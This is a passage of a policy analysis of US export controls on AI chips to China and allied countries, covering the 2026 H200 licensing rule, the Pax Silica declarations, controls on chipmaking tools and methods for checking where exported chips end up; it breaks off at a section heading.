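On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers in China, and other countries", with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Gulf News' *Trump says US will allow sale of Nvidia AI chips to China* places the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips at the time, which Trump kept off limits.

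Washington had already tried something similar with the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits on China. The administration first banned the chip, then allowed sales in July 2025 in return for 15 percent of the revenue (Alleyne, 2025, *Trump Says the US Will ‘Referee’ Nvidia’s Chip Talks with China*). Beijing responded by discouraging Chinese companies from buying it.

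### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits, at about 15,800 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, though its TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit. BIS can still refuse any application.

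The easier review covers only chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if the chips ship from a third country, or if the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, such as one in Frankfurt.

To qualify, the seller must certify several things about the chips, the buyer and the American market. A separate presidential proclamation imposes the tariff.

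| Condition | What it requires | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment in the United States before export | Security |
| End users | No military, intelligence or weapons users, including over a network | Security |
| Customer screening | The buyer's screening procedures, plus a list of intended remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia | Security |
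| Model weights | A buyer that rents out the chips transfers no weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS permission | Security |
| Site | A description of the buyer's physical security | Security |
| Volume cap | Exports of a product to China and Macau stay within 50 percent of the TPP shipped for use in the United States since its launch | Mostly domestic supply |
| American orders | Exports delay no American order and divert no factory capacity from American users | Domestic supply |
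| Tariff | 25 percent of the chips' value | Revenue |

The cap has some security value, since BIS says it wants to keep China's computing capacity below America's. But it applies to each product separately and is based on past sales in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s at home, it could seek to sell up to 500,000 to China, regardless of what the buyers could do with that many chips.

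The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25 percent as an import duty when the chips arrive from Taiwan. According to Mondaq (2026), the tariff covers chips in two narrow performance bands, one containing the H200 and the other the MI325X. Chips for American data centres, research, repairs and startups are exempt. The tariff does not single out China, but buyers elsewhere can have their chips shipped straight from Asia, so Chinese buyers bear most of the cost.

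Routing the chips through the United States for the tariff also made them less attractive to China. Chinese officials reportedly worried that chips passing through American territory might have hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. The laboratory test would have required the detour even without the tariff, but a test abroad could have served the same security purpose, so only the tariff strictly required the chips to enter the United States.

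### Who checks the buyer

The seller does most of the checking. Nvidia collects the buyer's screening procedures and list of remote users, and BIS confirms what it can by "any methods it deems appropriate". The rule doesn't give anyone the right to enter the Chinese data centre or require an assurance from the Chinese government, though the supercomputer security plans of the 1990s could include both. Individual licences may go further, and Nvidia says its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

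Reuters reported in November 2026 that a Chinese university with close ties to the armed forces had bought H200s in October, despite being on a US export blacklist. It is unclear whether the chips had entered China under a licence. Either the licence screening failed within months, or chips were reaching China outside the licensing system.

Chinese companies also commented on the conditions before BIS applied them. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress on 2 December that the Commerce Department had shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia early in the year. Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps from Tencent and Baidu, and Teter presented their position to American agencies. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, it is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits.

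Buyers also helped shape the terms in earlier cases. India negotiated over its Cray supercomputer, and five European governments worked out the tax agreements with the US Treasury. But those governments were accepting duties they would have to carry out themselves. In the chip sales to China, private companies commented on limits meant to restrain them, and they did so through a seller that wanted the sale.

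### Approved chips that did not arrive

Between December 2025 and May 2026, chipmakers asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figures on 19 November. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, four of the buyers are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to China's military. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, which together make up 31 percent of the approved chips. Being on the list does not in itself block an export licence, and BIS uses its own definition of a military user. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

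Beijing moved much more slowly. In December 2025 Chinese officials held emergency meetings and considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January they reportedly agreed to admit several hundred thousand H200s. By May about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but they had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, and Nvidia had delivered none. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

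That month Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities of the chips for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. Several large internet companies then got about 10,000 each. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, another 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval from Beijing.

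The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At the prices CNA reports for late 2025, before a shortage drove them up, that would buy well under 100,000 H200s, excluding the cost of the servers. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the two anonymous sources may have overestimated the stockpile. If the customs value matched the sale price, the tariff could have raised at most about $600 million from the $2.4 billion in sales.

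On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that she gave no reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That is misleading about demand, because Chinese companies wanted the chips but their government limited how many they could have. By late October, the unofficial price of an H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year.

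The January rule stayed in force after the shipments stopped. Bessent said in November that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. Trump has suggested that Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years.

### How the sales look from other countries

Soon after the H200 announcement, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks asked the Commerce Department how allies and partners had reacted, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). The question matters because the United States tells other governments that China's access to advanced chips is a security threat, which is harder to believe while it sells such chips to China and takes a quarter of their value.

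Nvidia had approval to sell Tencent 75,000 H200s, or about 1.19 billion TPP. That is about 99 times the 12 million TPP that a Malaysian data centre can provide to Chinese companies before the November 2026 limit applies. A Malaysian minister could reasonably wonder whether the United States objected to Chinese companies having computing power or to Malaysian companies earning money from supplying it.

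The administration can argue that Chinese buyers still get worse terms than buyers the administration calls partners. G42 and Humain received approval for Blackwell chips, while Chinese buyers may apply only for older ones. Stricter terms for riskier buyers would be a coherent policy that other governments could accept. But neither that policy nor the January rule explains why Tencent has a better chance of getting an H200 in Shenzhen than its subsidiary has in Frankfurt, where American officials could visit much more easily.

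So far the sales do not seem to have done much to reduce other governments' compliance with American rules. Malaysia and Singapore both promised cooperation in November 2026, almost a year after the H200 policy became public. Compliance would be more likely to fall if American pressure eased, because a government that thinks the rules are about money has little reason to follow them voluntarily.

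### Does controlled supply keep China dependent?

The administration also argues that selling chips to China directly benefits security. White House AI adviser David Sacks said that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost". On this view, Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, and Huawei will lose the customers it needs to catch up.

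In Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security* (2025), Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, called the idea that the H200 would keep China dependent "a delusion". He expects China to build its own industry regardless. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, disputed the evidence behind the decision to allow the sales. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, Moolenaar wrote that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that Huawei's next chip would probably be a step backwards.

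Events have mostly favoured Baker. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that the foreign share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. This is an imperfect test because so few H200s arrived. But Beijing showed that it could stop the purchases, and controlled sales can hardly create dependence if the buyer's government can block them.

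China's largest technology companies clearly still rely on American chips. The best evidence is their demand for a weaker product, Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. But Nvidia designed the card to stay within the export limits, so these sales probably give BIS little opportunity to set conditions. The United States may be able to keep Chinese companies as customers without gaining any influence over what they do.

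### The AI talks of September and November

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva two years earlier, the Chinese side tied progress on AI safety to easing the chip controls, according to former Biden administration officials. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* that discussing chips in separate meetings could improve the atmosphere, and the two governments have since separated the discussions.

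Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments afterwards announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and another exchange by November. They did not define what counts as an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The channel was still not operating by mid-November, according to VOA (2026).

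The American accounts sometimes report more agreement than the Chinese ones. The White House said the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Two months later, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) still used the term "artificial intelligence" in its account of Xi's remarks.

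After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the interview, Bessent described its scope in two ways, as "any military decisions" and as a "major military operation". A drone that chose a single target without a human would break the broader version but perhaps not the narrower one.

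In the published Chinese account, Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but does not mention weapons. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments put the agreement in writing, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports.

According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and later of moderate safety regulations. He had told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An agreement between two presidents fits that position better than a treaty open to all countries.

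Chip supply does not seem to have been part of either round. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said nobody had raised export controls in the New York AI talks. In November, neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

The two governments bargain over chips through trade instead. In September 2025 Washington widened its trade blacklist to cover the subsidiaries of firms already on it. Beijing answered in October by tightening its export rules for rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and both sides shelved their measures under a truce. When BIS announced its rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting, China's commerce ministry again threatened countermeasures. Malaysia and Saudi Arabia have no comparable way to retaliate against an American chip rule.

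### If both powers accepted the same term

If the United States and China applied the same written condition to their chip exports, other states would have few alternative suppliers. The United States tried to do this for supercomputers by recruiting Japan. Nuclear exports are the closer precedent because they involved two rivals. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and in 1975 the Soviet Union joined the Western exporters' meetings in London.

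The United States and China could support some conditions on AI chip sales for the same reason. Bessent said in May that the two sides wanted to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors". If American and Chinese suppliers both required data centres to guard model weights against theft, buyers could not avoid the requirement by switching supplier, and could not easily dismiss it as a product of the rivalry between the two countries. Customer screening in its current American form could never become a shared condition, because it treats Chinese companies as the risk.

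Nothing agreed so far is a condition of chip supply. The incident channel links two governments, and the military understanding concerns their own armed forces. Other countries could still cite the military understanding as a standard for proper conduct, but without a text they would have to choose between Bessent's two versions of it. Smaller powers might also resent a rule that two governments wrote without them, much as middle-tier countries resented the AI Diffusion Rule.

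### Huawei's chips as an alternative

Huawei is the most obvious alternative for buyers who dislike American terms, but its output was still small in 2025. An estimate in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* put production of its Ascend 910B chip that year at 200,000, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. The estimate assumed no growth since 2024, so it may well have been too low. Chinese suppliers' rising share of their home market suggests that output has grown since.

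Even so, Huawei probably has few chips to spare for foreign buyers. Chinese companies have been paying steeply inflated prices for H200s and renting chips abroad. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* gives one estimate that these rented chips supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power. The November rule is likely to push some of that demand back towards Huawei.

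Huawei's known offers abroad have been modest. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the company had offered a few thousand older Ascend chips to potential customers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, without closing a deal. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but the ministry withdrew the statement within a day. Both quantities are far smaller than the 35,000 GB300s that Humain later won approval to buy.

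The public accounts of these offers mention no customer screening, site inspections or government assurances. But BIS warned in 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere could breach American rules, and G42 and Humain both gave up Huawei equipment to secure American supply. Huawei's chips may therefore be the riskier choice for a buyer that also wants Nvidia's, even without formal conditions.

### China's proposals for AI governance

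China has promoted its own AI principles to other governments. In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which upholds every country's equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply. A foreign ministry spokesperson repeated the objection to exclusive groups when ten countries signed an American-led declaration in November 2026. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, at a conference there, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026).

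The principle of equal access is likely to appeal to countries that the United States placed in its middle tier or on its November licence list. They can endorse it easily because it sets few duties that a government could violate, but this makes it weak as a shared standard. China also cannot yet supply enough chips to give the principle much practical meaning.

China's rare earth rules of October 2025 closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, which Beijing has long condemned. They required licences even for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material or with Chinese technology. If China revives them, a manufacturer in a third country could need permission from both the Chinese and American governments to sell the same product.

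## Pax Silica and the move from bilateral deals to shared declarations

Each Gulf chip agreement was between the United States and a single buyer. Since December 2025, the State Department has also been asking many governments to sign the same texts. Its initiative, Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace"), covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads it and, according to ABC Color, has described it as a nimbler forum than the G7 or G20. The Commerce Department still issues the chip licences, so the officials who negotiate these declarations do not control the supply.

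### Who has signed

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its launch on 12 December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January, as the Hudson Institute notes, and India signed in February during its AI Impact Summit. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway joined in the spring. The European Union, Germany and Greece signed on 23 June. Later that week Portugal, Kazakhstan and six Latin American countries, including Argentina and Chile, joined at the second summit in Washington. Italy signed in July, and Lithuania's foreign minister said in September that his country planned to join, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

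The published totals differ slightly, probably because sources disagree about when the Netherlands signed. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists it among the signatories at the launch, while other accounts call it a partner that had not signed. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that it joined in June with the EU. The announced signatories, including the Netherlands, total 26 countries plus the EU, while The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* counts 26 signatories in all.

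| Text | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch; 26 or 27 by November 2026, including the EU |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States |

The June statement, which has the most signatories, is the least related to chip security. Its signatories commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex (2026).

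Anews, citing Helberg's remarks to the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration a week after the first ten signatories. By early December, their signing had not been publicly confirmed.

### The wording of the first declaration

Later signatories get the same text as the first declaration. The Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, a copy from September 2026, matches the one Japan published at the launch almost word for word. But the text falls well short of a shared standard, because the signatories recognise, encourage, seek and intend without accepting any specific duty that a government could violate.

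In December 2025, NE Global printed a stronger version of the declaration, presenting it as the complete text. It includes the phrase "countries or entities of concern", which is missing from the official text in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). In NE Global's version, the signatories seek to build "only" trusted networks and data centres, free from the control of such countries. In the official text, they seek to build trusted ones, without either restriction. The official text also has "cooperation on the enforcement" of their policies rather than "coordinating the enforcement".

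NE Global probably had an earlier draft. If so, the edits show roughly how much the other governments were willing to accept. A commitment to build only trusted data centres would have been close to G42 and Humain's promise to give up Huawei equipment, but it would have applied to whole countries.

### How the San Francisco text defines what to protect

The ten governments that met in San Francisco agreed on two definitions. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, and the means of producing them, according to the full text in Tulsa Today. A technology qualifies if "hostile actors" could use it to gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants. It also qualifies if its unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to their economic and national security.

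The test depends on consequences, whereas BIS relies mainly on measurements. An exporter can calculate from a datasheet whether a chip exceeds 4,800 TPP, but not whether an advantage is "meaningful". The history of supercomputer controls suggests that this looser definition will stay relevant longer than a numerical threshold. It also lets each government decide what counts as meaningful. The signatories did not name China or define a hostile actor, so an American sale of H200 chips to Tencent does not contradict the text, nor would a Singaporean one.

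The second definition, of critical infrastructure, covers the physical and digital systems that support AI supply chains and on which the participants' security, economies and essential services depend. Its examples are ports, terminals, transport, communications and logistics networks, the energy and computer systems they need, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The list omits data centres, though the general wording surely covers them and the December declaration names them. The examples suggest that the drafters were at least as worried about foreign control of ports and cargo data as about who rents AI chips.

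The promise on enforcement is weaker than some news reports imply. In the preamble, the governments reaffirm "the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies", and "respective" means that each country keeps its own rules. Singapore could therefore sign on 15 November and declare two days later, without contradiction, that it does not enforce other countries' export controls. The clause also repeats the December declaration, so the new definitions are the main addition.

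Closer enforcement usually requires agencies to share leads on particular shipments. The United States, Japan and South Korea had already launched a joint effort to do this after their leaders met at Camp David in 2023, according to a speech published by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

### The working groups

The declaration commits its signatories to setting up working groups but does not list them. The State Department has proposed five:

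- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- AI adoption in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The last is the most natural place to turn chip conditions into common rules. Officials discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (*Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco*, 2026). The World Customs Organization needed three years to produce its container security standard, even with a permanent staff.

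### Which chip conditions carried over

Very little of what Washington asked of individual chip buyers appears in the San Francisco text.

| Term in the bilateral chip deals | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|
| Prevent diversion | Describes illicit and unauthorised transfer as dangers; requires no particular measure |
| Guard the site | A general statement that protection is a "shared endeavor" |
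| Limit remote access | Not mentioned, though "misuse" might cover it |
| Screen customers | Absent |
| Report to the supplier and admit checks | Absent |
| Give up Huawei equipment | Absent; treats "hostile control" of infrastructure as a danger |
| Invest in the United States | Absent |
| Receive a stated number of chips | Absent |

The declaration sets no technical standards for data centres and provides for no inspectors or penalties. A government that ignored it would face only measures the United States could already take.

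The signatories did not promise supply either. In the December declaration, they undertook to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. In November they recognised only the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". A government considering expensive security duties would want more in return.

Dropping the investment pledges makes the text easier for other countries to copy, because few can offer a trillion dollars. But the text also leaves out the customer checks, which were the most useful part for preventing diversion.

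Signing did not spare Singapore from new chip controls. Within a day of the ceremony, BIS released its rule on remote access, which put Singapore, a coalition member from the first day, among the five countries that newly need chip licences. Qatar did better, reaching a chip agreement eight days after the signing, but that agreement came from the Commerce Department and has its own security terms. Nothing public suggests that signing earned Qatar the chips.

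The coalition's projects still depend on separate negotiations. In April, the United States and the Philippines announced plans for a technology hub of about 1,620 hectares in Tarlac province. In May, a Philippine official said that Washington had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity. Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026) quotes President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. as saying on 20 November that "there is no deal yet". Jurisdiction was still unsettled seven months after the Philippines signed the common declaration.

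### Japanese and Dutch controls on chipmaking tools

A supplier's terms spread more easily when rival suppliers impose them too. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinated suppliers' terms for reactors, and CoCom did the same for sales to the Soviet bloc. For AI, the nearest equivalent concerns chipmaking machines. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make many of them. The Dutch company ASML leads in lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Tokyo Electron and other Japanese firms make other essential tools.

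When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, American manufacturers feared that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their customers. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023 but did not publish it.

Japan and the Netherlands each put the understanding into their own law. In July 2023, Japan began controlling exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, with easier procedures for about 40 friendly destinations. The Dutch began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines that September. They had withheld the company's best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, from China since 2019. Neither government named China in its new rules.

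The match was incomplete because the Dutch rules did not cover some older ASML immersion machines that could still help make fairly advanced chips. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over such machines if they contained any American parts and were going to certain advanced Chinese plants. In September 2024, the Dutch government extended its own licensing to these machines and regained control over a Dutch company's exports. It may have accepted the restriction partly to remove the American one.

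BIS then rewarded this kind of alignment in December 2024, when it extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries.

The Japanese and Dutch controls are better evidence of adoption than a signature on the San Francisco text, because officials administer them and the governments can punish companies that break them. But both governments acted under American pressure, and it is hard to know whether they would keep the same lists without it.

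### The MATCH Act

Maintenance remained a large gap. American rules had stopped American engineers from servicing tools in China's advanced chip plants, while Dutch and Japanese companies could still service many of the machines they had sold there. Like the supercomputers of the 1980s, chipmaking tools are hard to run for long without the maker's engineers and spare parts, so whoever controls servicing keeps some influence after the sale.

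In 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed the MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. As introduced, it would give American diplomats 150 days to persuade allies to match US controls on key chipmaking tools, including parts and servicing. If an ally refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to that country's exports, on the legal basis that the machines contain American technology. ASML would be exposed because its San Diego subsidiary makes light sources for its lithography machines.

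Supporters of the threat can argue that a partial control harms American toolmakers without stopping Chinese chipmakers. That was the problem in 2022, and years of quiet talks have not fully solved it. The threat might also produce an agreement that nobody has to enforce. But it would give foreign toolmakers a reason to remove American parts from their designs, and their governments would be obeying an American deadline. The 2023 understanding at least let Japan and the Netherlands write the rules themselves. When the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026, Dutch officials and companies were already worried that further limits on sales to China would damage the industry.

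The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

### Selling the whole package

The United States can also build its terms into the AI products it exports. President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. They name the countries they want to sell to and the government help they need. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support, and federal agencies can offer loans, guarantees and diplomatic backing.

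Selling a package could make security terms easier to enforce. If an American cloud company runs the data centre, it can screen customers and keep logs as part of its ordinary service. It can also suspend an account or stop updating a model. A chip seller has little control over a chip after delivery. A country with few specialists might prefer to buy these protections rather than build its own.

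Chips sold in a package still need any export licence they would need if sold alone, so the programme adds finance and promotion but does not guarantee supply. It also would not automatically produce common rules, because each package could have different contracts. Other governments could see what they were being asked to accept only if the department published a standard set of security terms and applied it to every package.

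Pax Silica could help find customers for American technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the coalition appears to be the front end of the effort to promote that technology abroad. This fits the December declaration's emphasis on access, but it also gives critics a reason to doubt that the label "trusted" is based purely on security.

### The argument about dependence

European critics make that case most forcefully. In infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, the political scientist Benjamin Bürbaumer describes the initiative as an American attempt to secure the entire AI supply chain, from raw materials to paying customers. The writer Evgeny Morozov argues that Washington wants to export dependence rather than products. The infoLibre article gives the hypothetical example of a member that sells semiconductors to both China and the United States. The declaration does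 not forbid this, but Washington could decide that the country was no longer trustworthy, and other members might then cut it off to protect their own business with the United States.

Helberg replies that digital sovereignty, the idea that Europe should build its own versions of essential technology, produces synchronised mediocrity. He prefers "innovation sovereignty", in which each country develops a speciality that strengthens the whole group. Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, makes a similar argument for "Collaborative Sovereignty" in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*.

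Specialisation does give some members bargaining power. The United States could not easily replace the Dutch company ASML, for example. Greece or Paraguay would have much less to withhold, and Helberg's answer does little to reassure them. But the critics attribute too much to the declaration itself, because Washington could refuse chips to an uncooperative country long before Pax Silica existed. The greater risk of dependence comes from buying a complete American package, because a country would then have to replace its cloud provider, models and applications together if relations worsened.

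The European Commission presents joining Pax Silica as compatible with independence. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes international cooperation as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty" and points to the Commission's recent plans to strengthen European chip supply. According to infoLibre, France dropped its opposition because the declaration was non-binding. The lack of binding duties therefore helped the coalition grow, and trying to add inspections or penalties could reopen the dispute.

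European governments were more cautious about the next text. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that they objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to regulate. The signed version settles the terminology with a footnote explaining that some participants use "super intelligence" to mean AI. The worry about regulation is harder to settle, because the EU has a binding AI law and the first proposed working group is about "pro-innovation" policy.

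Americans have doubts as well. Bean defends the coalition in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but reports complaints that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and odd in its membership, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

### China's objection to exclusive groups

The day after the San Francisco signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed ideological dividing lines and "exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The State Department had said when Pax Silica began that it was meant to reduce dependence on suppliers who could use that dependence as leverage, not to isolate any one country, according to VOA.

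China has reason to doubt this. Members worry most about their dependence on China, and Reuters reported in August that Washington planned to tell partners to pick sides in the AI race. But China, which according to The Standard is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, also restricts exports of materials that other countries need. Its complaint about exclusion would be more convincing if it gave up that leverage.

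So far, the members have not behaved like an exclusive bloc. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026 and which now has 37 members. Days after signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to hold an AI dialogue with China on safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister talked with Chinese leaders about practical cooperation on AI in health care and manufacturing.

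## How compliance with chip conditions can be checked

The San Francisco Declaration provides for no inspections, and in the Gulf chip deals the United States does the checking itself. Other governments therefore can't see whether buyers keep their promises, and they have less reason to adopt a condition if buyers seem likely to get away with breaking it. AI chips are also hard to check because an inspector can count them, but a company can misuse them over a network without moving them.

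### Counting chips on site

In an end-use check, officials visit a buyer to see whether exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. At a data centre, they compare serial numbers on the machines with those on record. They don't have to look at every chip. Suppose 5 percent of a site's chips have gone, and inspectors ask to see 60 chips picked at random from the records. The chance that at least one of the 60 is missing is

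$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

If only 1 percent of the chips are missing, the chance that inspectors ask for a missing one falls to about 45 percent, and they would need to ask for about 300 chips to raise it back to 95 percent. A short visit can therefore expose a large diversion but could easily miss a small one.

The calculation assumes that the records are right. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that BIS knows how many chips it has licensed to a buyer over time, which is not the same as how many the buyer holds today. Ordinary export rules don't require data centres to keep inventory logs. Operators in the data centre validation programme had to keep these logs and report twice a year, but BIS abolished the programme in November 2026.

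Labels can also mislead inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that dummy servers had stood in for real ones during an inspection. Inspectors can guard against this by switching machines on and verifying each chip's identity with its built-in cryptographic key. But they will still miss anything that happens after they leave, and a count of chips does not show who uses them.

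Inspections cost the host country little money. The larger burden is political, because foreign officials enter private buildings on its territory. India resisted such access when it bought a Cray supercomputer.

Current figures for how many officers BIS has abroad, and how many AI data centres they visit each year, are hard to find, so it is difficult for other governments to judge how likely a violator is to face an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald trace many of the agency's enforcement problems to a lack of money and ageing technology. They think the agency would still be short of money even if Congress granted the $450 million that the Trump administration wants for it in fiscal year 2027.

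They suggest two cheaper checks. In the first, staff walk through the data centre with a camera while an auditor gives them unpredictable instructions, which makes it harder to substitute AI-generated video. In the second, BIS picks a few serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate. Data centres already remove chips when they fail. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. The second check would save inspectors a journey, but some governments might find it more humiliating for local companies to hand in equipment at an American embassy than for inspectors to visit.

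### Reports and customer screening

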